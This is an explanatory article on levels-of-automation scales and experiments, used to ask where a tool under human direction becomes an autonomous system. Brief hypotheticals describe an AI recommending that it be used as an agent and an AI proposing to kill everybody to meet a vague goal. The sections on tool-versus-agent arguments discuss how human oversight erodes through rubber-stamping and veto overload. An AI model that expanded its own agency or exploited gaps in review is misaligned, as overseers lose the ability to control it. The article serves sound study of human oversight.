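# Levels-of-automation frameworks as tests of where tool use becomes autonomy

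## Why use automation levels to tell a tool from an autonomous system?

Automation is a machine doing part or all of a task that a person would otherwise do. A level of automation is a rank on a scale that describes how the person and the machine divide the work of choosing what to do, approving it and carrying it out. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the best-known early scale in 1978. The standards body SAE International later wrote one for automated driving, and since 2023 researchers have proposed several for AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to carry out a request through a series of actions. A typical scale runs from the person doing everything at the bottom to the machine doing everything at the top. Somewhere in between, a tool under human direction may become a system that in effect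 makes the decisions itself.

The early scales grew out of an engineering problem, how to split work between people and machines. Nobody designed them to find where tool use becomes autonomy, but people have since borrowed them for arguments about control because they grade how much a machine does on its own, which the word "tool" leaves all or nothing.

### From the Fitts list to graded scales

Engineers use the term "function allocation" for dividing up work. The consultancy Human Factors International, in *Cool stuff and UX resources*, describes it as deciding whether a person, a technology or some mix of the two will accomplish a particular function. Designers weigh error rates, fatigue, cost, hazards and whether people want to do the job.

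The founding document is a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It contains 11 short statements comparing people with the machines of the day, now known as the Fitts list. People were rated better at detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed, force, routine repetition and deduction. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors hedged, since they could not foresee later machines. According to Human Factors International, the US Federal Aviation Administration still refers to the list.

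Critics soon found a flaw in the rule. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that once a designer describes people in the same terms as machines, a machine can replace them, and they are left out of the design. Fitts had made much the same point a year earlier, that anyone who understands exactly how a person performs a function has the model for a device that performs it. A simpler problem was that either a person or a machine could do many tasks acceptably, and a designer need not assign each task permanently.

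Cheap computers then made supervisory control common. In this arrangement, which the list did not cover, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer runs the process. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT were building an experimental remote arm of this kind, with undersea work in mind. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator would guide the arm to the nut, record the position and enter a short program that made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull back. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back in, let go and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could take control at any moment.

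It is hard to say whether that job is manual or automatic. The arm does all the moving and determines whether the nut is free, but it uses a rule that the operator chose. Sheridan, in *Automation*, called it silly to regard automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive. The essay divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A person might do all of these or hardly any, so automation is a matter of degree, and a scale is the natural way to record it.

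By the end of the twentieth century, the standard question was which functions of a system designers should automate, and to what extent. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They added that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. Supervising a job is different from doing it, and can go wrong in different ways. Sheridan included misplaced trust, the abandonment of responsibility, and deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work.

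### What the word "autonomous" runs together

Autonomy, in the ordinary engineering sense, is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. This definition covers at least three separate questions, and a system can rate as more autonomous on one than on another.

A machine can perform an entire action while deciding almost nothing about it. In the nut-and-bolt example, the arm performs the action, but the operator has formal authority, meaning that the rules treat the decision as theirs. The operator's judgement also settles the outcome, because they picked the nut, the sequence of movements and the force that counted as "free".

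A driver who follows a navigation app's every instruction without thinking is still legally responsible for the car, but the app determines the route. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, calls such drivers "appendages" of the software and points out that when enough of them obey at once, they change the traffic itself. Human approval can also become a formality through rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's proposals without assessing them. Gwern sees signs that operational pressure has been pushing the people who oversee American military drones towards this. In these cases the system has effective autonomy, meaning that its choices determine what happens although a person formally holds the decision. A rough sign of effective autonomy is that the person would have accepted a bad proposal as readily as a good one.

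A person can follow a machine's advice without being in that condition. Suppose one driver knows the city and checks the route before accepting it, and another accepts it without looking. Only the first would reject a route that led down a flooded road. On an ordinary day, though, both make the same journey and an observer could not tell them apart, so the question about judgement is much harder to answer than the questions about action and authority.

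Choosing means is also different from choosing ends. Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a user may supply a system's goal, or the system may develop goals of its own. A top chess program chooses its own moves, including ones no person could predict, but it generally does nothing except play chess.

Most delegated work has less precisely defined goals than chess. *Tools versus agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that, when asked to prevent human suffering, proposes two plans. One would kill everybody, and the other would cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Both plans meet the stated goal. When a goal is that vague, whoever picks the means also decides what the goal is. A person who sets the goal but delegates the means therefore has less control than it seems, unless the goal is specific or the person understands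 the plans well enough to tell them apart.

### Who wants a line

Unlike a designer dividing up a cockpit's tasks, people who propose that AI should remain a tool need a boundary between tools and autonomous systems, and they do not all draw it in the same place.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) drew the line between a "tool" and an "agent" at execution. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The tool then summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. He argued that such a program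 has no instruction to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

Even Karnofsky's line between a tool and an autonomous system wasn't fixed. When the software proposed collecting more data, he would let programmers remove particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. The reply from the institute, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the idea a "planning Oracle". The new name emphasizes that the software finishes planning before the person sees anything, which the word "tool" obscures.

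Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He uses "Tool AI" for powerful systems that don't fully combine all three and that people can control to a degree that matches their capability. His examples include narrow, controllable agents, so a system that counts as an agent for Karnofsky can count as a tool for Aguirre. In an interview covered by TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he described tools more loosely as systems that "sit there until you ask them to do something", which fits a chatbot better than a narrow agent halfway through a long job. The difference could matter in court, because Aguirre wants strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties and safe harbours for developers of more limited ones, and someone would have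 to decide which group a given product belongs to.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, focuses on how often a person steers an AI system. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) set out "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration, which aims to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power. For AI, it favours tools that enhance human thinking over tools that replace it. Buterin contrasts image generators that take one instruction and then do everything with an editing program in which an artist and the software revise a draft together. He argues that human feedback at each step weakens the incentive to hand high-level planning to the machine. He still held this view in February 2026, when he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details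 of Major Ethereum Updates*). One could at least measure feedback distance, in minutes or actions between human corrections, though frequent input doesn't guarantee that a person is really steering.

### The pressure on tools to become agents

Gwern argues that tools will not stay tools wherever anyone draws the line, and gives two reasons.

One pressure to remove human steps is economic. If a human step takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore at most double its speed. The pressure grows as the machine improves. If the machine needs nine seconds and the human check needs one, dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the same one-second check takes more than half of the total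 time.

The other reason is that a system that can act should learn better than one that only answers questions, because it can also choose which data to learn from, run its own experiments and decide where to use its computation. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, as Gwern notes.

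Gwern's best illustration is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, the programs took over most of the playing. People chose among the moves the programs suggested, and no longer had to be grandmasters to contribute. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Since then, people's role has mostly been to prepare openings.

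*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It book website, attributes the laboratories' push towards agents to business sense and what users want. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool might even recommend the change. If you ask it for the best plan within your resources, it may suggest using itself as an agent, because it may be the most effective resource you own. Buterin is interested in keeping people involved, but he thinks that humans commanding a superintelligent machine would be an "incredibly unstable equilibrium", because civilisations that let the machines take over would outcompete those that did not.

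None of this makes the outcome certain. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure will always be there. Karnofsky had already addressed a version of the argument in which people build agents to win a race for power, and answered that it called for security measures against those people. Aguirre proposes using the law to push back, through liability and caps on computing power. Such measures work best against a change that outsiders can see, as when a company gives its software the power to act. They are much less effective when the software stays the same but the person in charge of it loses the skill or the time to check it.

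### What a usable test needs

A test for the point where tool use becomes autonomy should meet three requirements.

A test that separates tools from autonomous systems needs a criterion that somebody can observe. Inspectors could check whether a program can send a payment without a human keystroke, or how often reviewers reject a proposal that contains a planted error. "The human remains in control" is a conclusion, and two honest inspectors could disagree about it.

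It also needs a justified threshold. A scale with ten ranks has nine boundaries, and the order of the ranks is no reason to choose one boundary as the point where the machine takes over. A justification would connect the boundary to something that matters, for instance that beyond it the person no longer has the time to stop a mistake, or the information to recognise one.

The test's result must also change when the human's actual role changes. Karnofsky's distinction does well on the other requirements, since anyone with the source code can see whether a program displays its answer or executes it, and he gives a reason for caring about the difference. But it fails this one, because Google Maps is a tool by his definition whether the driver studies the route or follows it without using any judgement. Advanced chess would be a fair way to check any proposed test. While the program was taking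 over the play, a person still had the formal right to choose each move and still made it on the board. A good test would have given one answer in the late 1990s and a different one in 2007.

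## Where on the Sheridan–Verplank scale does the human stop deciding?

The Sheridan–Verplank scale came from research on undersea vehicles. By the 1970s, human divers were reaching the limits of the depths at which they could work safely, and death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. A teleoperator, a remotely controlled vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms, could go deeper without risking anyone. But it was clumsy, its cameras worked poorly in murky water, and its operator had to cope with delayed and noisy signals. Nobody could yet build a robot to do these jobs alone, so Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described how a person and a computer might run such a vehicle together.

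The levels are a list of those arrangements. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were a reply to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and were not meant in the original paper as guidance for designers. The table below gives them in the shortened form that most people know. The right-hand column is not part of the scale, but it follows from the descriptions.

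| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts when the time runs out |
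| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

### What the short list left out

People usually cite this list from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but it is older. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) printed the same ten lines, and Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) took a nearly identical version from a 1992 work by Sheridan.

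The original table filled three pages. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to it in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* and found two columns beside each description, one for the human's functions and one for the computer's. The functions were requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Arrows between the columns showed which functions depended on which. For example, the computer got the options because the person had requested them.

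Only the human could request options in that table, and only the computer could do the telling. Johnson and colleagues infer that Sheridan and Verplank assumed a person who starts the activity and then has a duty to monitor it. The short list describes only the computer, so it doesn't show who started the activity. Their example is a level 6 machine, which can do all the work of the task itself, even though six out of ten sounds like partial autonomy. The machine is fully autonomous if autonomy means managing without help, but it has no autonomy if the word means freedom from outside direction, because it works only when a person asks it to.

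The short list also dropped the table's title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant that a computer had full control of one step. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough, and that a robot car that can drive a set course alone may not be able to go out for groceries. Calling something "a level 10 system" without naming the step leaves out most of the information, because a person could hand over a hundred routine steps at level 10 and keep the one that matters, or do the reverse.

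At level 6, the 1978 table had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the later list gives the human a "restricted time to veto". This change bears directly on where the human stops deciding, because the later wording limits the time to intervene without guaranteeing that it will be long enough. Even the 1978 table was incomplete because, as Johnson and colleagues noticed, it didn't include "stop" among its functions.

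### Suggestion and approval

Level 4 is arguably the threshold because the computer now compares the options and shows the person only its choice. Anyone who wants something else has to think of it unaided. Inagaki places an expert system that lists several diagnoses of a problem, with a degree of belief in each, at level 2 or 3, and one that shows only the likeliest diagnosis at level 4. Both systems could run the same calculation, but a user of the second wouldn't learn whether another diagnosis was almost as likely.

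Medicine already officially uses the word "autonomous" at about this point on the scale. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI software for the codes American doctors use to report their services. In its lowest autonomous category, the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject the recommendation. The classification dates from 2022, and a panel approved a revision in 2026 that kept its basic structure, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

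A suggestion can also leave very little time for thought. When the collision-avoidance system on an airliner predicts a mid-air collision, it issues an advisory such as "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should start to climb within five seconds. Inagaki still puts this at level 4, because pilots may disregard an advisory that they are sure is wrong, and because the device cannot move the aircraft. A pilot who can see the other aircraft might well be sure within five seconds whether the advisory is wrong, but in cloud the same pilot would probably just climb.

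Level 4 is a questionable threshold because its justification also applies to lower levels. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when the machine that gets the options can filter them and the person has no other way to know what they were. That can happen at level 3, where the computer discards most of the options, and even at level 2 if the person cannot tell whether the "complete" set is complete. At level 4, an experienced doctor who sees a single suggested treatment may still think of three others at once. Whether the human is still deciding therefore depends on what they know about the options independently of the machine, which the scale doesn't measure.

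At level 5 the computer gains the means to act. Karnofsky's line between displaying an answer and executing it seems to fall near here, though it is unclear on which side he would put a program that displays its answer, waits for a "yes" and then executes it. The change arguably matters because carrying out a plan by hand gives a person a second chance to spot a mistake, which approving it with a click does not.

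In practice, the gap between levels 4 and 5 can be tiny. An air traffic controller who accepts a computer's suggested instruction might read it to the pilot over the radio or send it by data link with a single key. Using the single key is almost the same as working at level 5. The National Research Council allows either method at levels 2 to 4, so it rates how actions are carried out on a separate scale with two values, manual and automatic.

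Requiring approval is also a safeguard, because if the controller at level 5 leaves the room, the computer sends nothing. The controller may approve suggestions without thinking, but people can follow suggestions just as thoughtlessly at level 4, so this is no reason to put the threshold between levels 4 and 5.

### When silence becomes consent

Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes from blocking the action when the human is silent to permitting it. People may be silent because they agree, but they may also be busy, asleep, confused or unaware that anything is pending. At level 6, the action goes ahead in all of these cases.

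This makes the boundary between levels 5 and 6 the strongest candidate so far. Anyone can test which side a system is on by leaving a proposal unanswered and seeing whether the system acts. There is also a reason to draw the line here, since above it a mistaken action can go ahead when no one responds. The AMA's categories change in a similar way. Its second autonomous category requires "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action" before the software's recommendation takes effect. In the AMA's earlier wording, a physician had to act before anything happened in the lowest category, while in the highest the software started treatment and a physician had to take the initiative to contest it.

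The objection to drawing the line between levels 5 and 6 is that a veto can involve more judgement than an approval. Someone who reads every proposal carefully at level 6 and stops the bad ones is deciding more than someone who routinely clicks "approve" at level 5. If the person has plenty of time to stop an action, as the 1978 table specifies, it may make little difference whether the action goes ahead by default or waits for approval.

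Whether the human has plenty of time to veto an action depends on the workload as well as the length of the veto period. Suppose a system proposes 200 actions an hour, each open to veto for two minutes, and a single reviewer needs one minute to check each action. Two minutes is enough to check any one action, but the reviewer can check at most 60 an hour, even without a pause. The other 140, or 70%, go ahead unchecked, as if the system were at level 7, although each was formally open to veto.

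A longer veto period would help only briefly. A proposal arrives every 18 seconds, so even with a one-hour limit the unread ones would pile up until they began to expire, and from then on 70% would again go unchecked. In general, if *n* actions arrive each hour and the reviewers can check only *c* of them, the unchecked share settles at 1 − *c*/*n*. To have every proposal checked, the system's operator would have to hire at least three more reviewers or slow the system down. The software could instead flag the 60 riskiest proposals each hour for review. That might work well, but the software's estimate of risk would then determine what the person sees, which is the filtering problem again.

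With the same workload at level 5, the reviewer would approve up to 60 actions an hour and the backlog would grow by 140 an hour. People would complain about the delay, whereas at level 6 the same shortage of human attention can go unnoticed until an unchecked action goes wrong. The default therefore matters, but level 5 is also likely to come under pressure. A reviewer told to keep up with the workload alone would have 18 seconds for each decision and might well start approving actions unread.

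### Finding out afterwards

Level 7 is the first level at which the person cannot stop the action before it happens. For anything irreversible, such as firing a weapon or giving an injection, it is hard to see how a person could be deciding at level 7 or above, unless they decided in advance by setting the machine's rule. The MIT arm turned the nut without the operator approving each turn, but it was following the operator's own rule.

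Many actions can be undone, and for these, being told afterwards can be nearly as good as having a veto. An email program that moves a message to the spam folder and lists it there acts at level 7, and the user can move the message back. The National Research Council similarly distinguishes passing an aircraft to another controller, which has predictable and fairly harmless results, from sending an instruction to a pilot, who might misunderstand or be unable to comply. It recommends lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertainty and risk. On that view, the acceptable level depends on the task, and the level at which losing control begins to matter probably does too.

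Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out, which can matter more than who acts. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine. The crew did not know the engine was failing. When the autopilot failed too, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it close to the water. The autopilot's corrections were useful in themselves, but they were dangerous because the crew did not know about them. Johnson and colleagues therefore doubt that starting an action always ranks above reporting one, since that depends on what the machine starts and what it has to report.

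By level 10, the person has clearly stopped deciding, at least for the step in question. But level 10 is too high to be much use as a threshold, because the human would still count as deciding when a computer launches a missile and then informs its operator.

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 is therefore the best single threshold for formal authority. It works poorly for advanced chess, where programs took over most of the playing between the late 1990s and 2007 but never made a move without a person. They offered moves or suggested one, which is level 4 at most, so the threshold does not register the change. The programs had taken over the analysis of the position, which the ten levels do not list separately.

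### Four stages, each with its own level

The National Research Council argued in 1998 that the ten levels best describe the selection of actions, and added a parallel scale for information. Two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high.

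In a hospital, a monitor might gather information about a patient and alert staff to abnormal symptoms. Software could analyse the symptoms to produce a diagnosis, other software could recommend a drug, and an automatic pump could deliver it. The hospital could automate any of these steps and leave the others to people. A doctor might choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and leave the choice of drug to the software.

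Automation at an early stage can be easy to overlook because nothing visibly happens. Inagaki explains that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may delay the fire bell to avoid distracting the pilots at a bad moment. The bell may not sound until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots commit to taking off. The pilots still fly the aircraft and make the decisions, but during the delay the automation determines what information they have.

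High automation at the last stage, on the other hand, can carry out a decision made entirely by humans. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had applied full thrust as soon as they were warned that they were about to hit the ground, but they forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have prevented the crash. The mechanism would have done what the pilots had already decided to do, without waiting for their approval.

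Once each stage has its own level, some pairs of systems have no order at all. One system is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Consider two hypothetical hospital systems, with illustrative levels:

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic system | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Dosing system | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

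The diagnostic system examines the patient's data and returns a diagnosis with a list of possible treatments. A doctor then picks one and gives it by hand. With the dosing system, a doctor examines and diagnoses the patient, then the software chooses a dose, which a pump delivers unless the doctor objects in time. The diagnostic system is more automated at the first two stages and the dosing system at the last two, so neither is more automated overall.

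One could rank the two systems by combining each one's four numbers into a score. A plain average gives the diagnostic system 4.75 and the dosing system 4, which makes the diagnostic system the more automated. Counting the last two stages double reverses the order, with totals of 22 for the diagnostic system and 30 for the dosing system. Neither method can be justified over the other from the numbers alone, and a cut-off on the combined score would depend on the weights chosen. Researchers who later pooled experiments by "degree of automation", a ranking in which higher levels and later stages both count as more, could not rank such a pair either.

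A cut-off at a single stage would sort every system into one group or the other, but it could label two systems the wrong way round. If a system counted as autonomous once it reached level 6 in selecting actions, the dosing system would be autonomous and the diagnostic system would be a tool. Suppose, though, that the doctor using the diagnostic system cannot check the diagnosis, and that the diagnosis leaves only one sensible treatment. The doctor still chooses from the list, but the diagnosis has already determined the treatment, so the system is effectively autonomous. The doctor using the dosing system, by contrast, has examined the patient and may notice that a dose makes no sense.

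### Endsley and Kaber's scale

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, built functions into their scale from the start. They took four, which were monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each to the human, the computer or both. The scale was meant for work such as flying, air traffic control and advanced manufacturing, in which people pursue several goals at once under time pressure. Unlike the 2000 model, it separates producing the options from choosing among them, so it can represent a person who chooses freely from a list that the computer wrote. Kaber and Endsley set out the ten levels as follows, with H for human and C for computer:

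| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action support | H and C | H | H | H and C |
| 3. Batch processing | H and C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared control | H and C | H and C | H | H and C |
| 5. Decision support | H and C | H and C | H | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | H and C | H and C | H and C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | H and C | C | H | C |
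| 8. Automated decision making | H and C | H and C | C | C |
| 9. Supervisory control | H and C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

The incomparability problem appears within this table. From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but no longer implements them alone. From 6 to 7, it takes over generating options but loses its share in selecting them. From 7 to 8, it takes over selecting but goes back to sharing the generating. Three of the nine steps up the scale therefore automate one function more and another less.

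In the table, the human selects alone up to level 5, shares the selection with the computer at level 6, selects alone again at level 7 and has no part in it from level 8, so there is no single point where the human stops choosing alone. Level 7, the "rigid system", is also the clearest case of choice without much control, because the computer generates every option. The table has no column for approval, veto or being informed, so it does not show the change of default between Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6. It also uses "supervisory control" differently. For Sheridan, the term could include planning and programming by the human, but here it names level 9, where the human only helps with the monitoring.

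Endsley and Kaber tested the levels with 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre. While the automation was working, the students eliminated the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. Performance with an "H and C" in the column for generating options therefore did not fall halfway between performance with a human and with a computer, and the order of the levels poorly predicted how well people and machines would work together.

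## Did experiments find a level at which people lose the ability to take over?

When automation fails, the person supervising it has to do the task by hand. Researchers call how well they do it "return-to-manual performance." If this performance collapsed at a particular level of automation, that level would be a natural place to draw the line between a tool and an autonomous system, because above it people would still have the right to take over but not the ability. Researchers have looked for such effects since the 1990s by giving people automation, letting it fail and measuring how well they then performed.

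### An expert system that stopped working

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an early experiment of this kind, in which students made decisions in a navigation task. It compared working by hand with four kinds of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. The system either suggested a decision, acted once the student agreed, acted unless the student vetoed it, or decided everything itself. These roughly match levels 4, 5, 6 and 10 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

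The system then failed, and the students had to decide unaided. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing now, what that means and what will happen next. Intermediate levels of automation preserved this awareness, and performance after the return to manual control, better than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person has to compare routes to choose one, but can watch a program choose on the same screen without comparing them.

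This suggested that designers should aim for the middle of the scale. But the experiment found only slower decisions, a much less serious problem than losing the ability to take over.

### The lumberjack effect

Some later experiments found that people did worse after a failure if the system had been more automated, while others found no such effect. In 2014, four researchers pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Three of them and a new co-author later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), which explains the idea behind the meta-analysis. "DOA" means degree of automation.

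The name comes from felling trees, because a taller tree falls harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails. For example, a more highly automated version of software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation should make them faster and more accurate, but do more harm if it breaks down or makes a mistake.

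To test this, the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, counting both level and stage, with manual work at the bottom. Some pairs of conditions can't be ranked this way, but none of the 18 experiments happened to include one.

The team then ranked the same conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless their results differed by a statistically significant amount. A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of the original papers had reported them, so the team used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

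Tau compares every pair of conditions in an experiment. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the better result, and *D* the number in which it had the worse one. Let *A* be the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *R* the number that differ in result. Allowing for ties, the formula is:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *R*)

A tau of +1 means results always improved with more automation, −1 means they always got worse, and 0 means there was no consistent direction. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better at the highest than at the other two, which tie. Results are better with more automation in two of the three pairs and worse in none, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

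Tau doesn't require equal steps between ranks, which suits levels of automation. It also doesn't measure how large the differences are. If people take significantly longer to respond at each higher degree of automation, tau is −1 whether each step adds a second or a minute.

The team calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results. The last column gives the probability of an average at least that far in the predicted direction if automation had no effect.

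| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .05 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .06 |

The benefit of automation to routine performance is well supported, since 12 of the 16 experiments found it and only one found the opposite. It is less certain that more automation harms return-to-manual performance. Of the nine experiments that measured this, five found that performance declined with more automation, two found no relation, and two found a positive correlation, though one of those was almost zero.

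The probabilities also come from one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests would double them to about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

### A critical boundary between analysis and choice

The team next looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. They found no clear influence from people's training and experience, the number of tasks they had to do at once or the design of the display. But the trade-off did seem to depend on whether the automation only analysed information or also helped select an action. The team called the step between these stages a critical boundary.

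In the six experiments with conditions on both sides of the boundary, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 overall. The team's explanation resembles the one from 1995. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, so someone who actively chooses each action should stay more aware of the situation. The team recommended that designers leave people at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions where taking over matters.

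This boundary is lower than the one between levels 5 and 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, where the system begins to act unless the person objects. A program that diagnoses patients crosses it by also recommending a drug, even if the doctor is free to refuse. If the finding is right, people start to become much worse at taking over while every decision still formally needs their approval.

However, the figure of −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary, because the meta-analysis has no return-to-manual result for the other four. The two experiments, from 2011 and 2012, have taus of −1 and −.82, which average −.91. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. A boundary that is supposed to hold for automation in general needs support from more than one group, though this is no reason to distrust the experiments.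 The routine figure uses all six experiments, although their taus average +.74 rather than the published +.68.

The seven experiments that did not cross the boundary have an average return-to-manual tau of about −.17, so their decline looks much less consistent than that in the two experiments that the boundary is based on. However, one of the seven, the 1995 navigation experiment, has a tau of −.84, almost as consistent a decline as in those two. It could not compare the two sides of the boundary because all four kinds of help in it involved choosing a decision, and no condition automated analysis alone.

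The team also identified the boundary after seeing the data and trying several other explanations. With so few experiments, some way of dividing them was likely to produce a large difference by chance. A new experiment designed to test the boundary would be much better evidence.

Even if the figure of −.90 is correct, it would show only that performance after a failure almost always got worse with more automation, not that it dropped sharply at one step. The team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without any drawback. In their view, each increase seemed to carry some risk, and crossing the boundary made the trade-off stronger.

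### Professional crews in a reactor control room

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, most of which used fairly simple tasks. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which models an entire nuclear power plant.

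Eight three-person crews each went through four versions of a scenario. In one, they followed the operating procedures by hand, and in the others a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work. The scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, lasting about half an hour, during which one relief valve stuck open. Later, a disturbance such as a leak triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown then triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to keep the reactor from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

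The lumberjack effect predicted that the crews would do worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such difference, and no reduction in workload either. Situation awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the prediction.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. They argued that the wrong thing had failed, that the measure of awareness was unsuitable, that eight crews were too few, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own opinions deserved more weight. Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and agreed with all but the first.

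The objection was that the valve had broken, not the procedure system. Software that still gives good help during a fault might well improve the crew's response, so the experiment would reveal little about losing that help. Skraaning and Jamieson responded in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that researchers had defined "automation failure" too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. They used airline accidents to show that automation can also fail people when, for example, a faulty sensor gives it bad data. In the reactor scenario, the stuck valve prevented the procedure system from going on to its next step, so the crew did have to step in, as people often must in real life. But the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the procedure system giving wrong instructions.

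The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings were, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that the crew might have worked out by the end of the scenario what had puzzled them earlier. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the stuck valve had kept causing trouble, so the operators had been dealing with it throughout rather than trying to remember a single event. This partly answers Endsley, but a rating of importance still isn't evidence that an operator knew the valve's position. The rise in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

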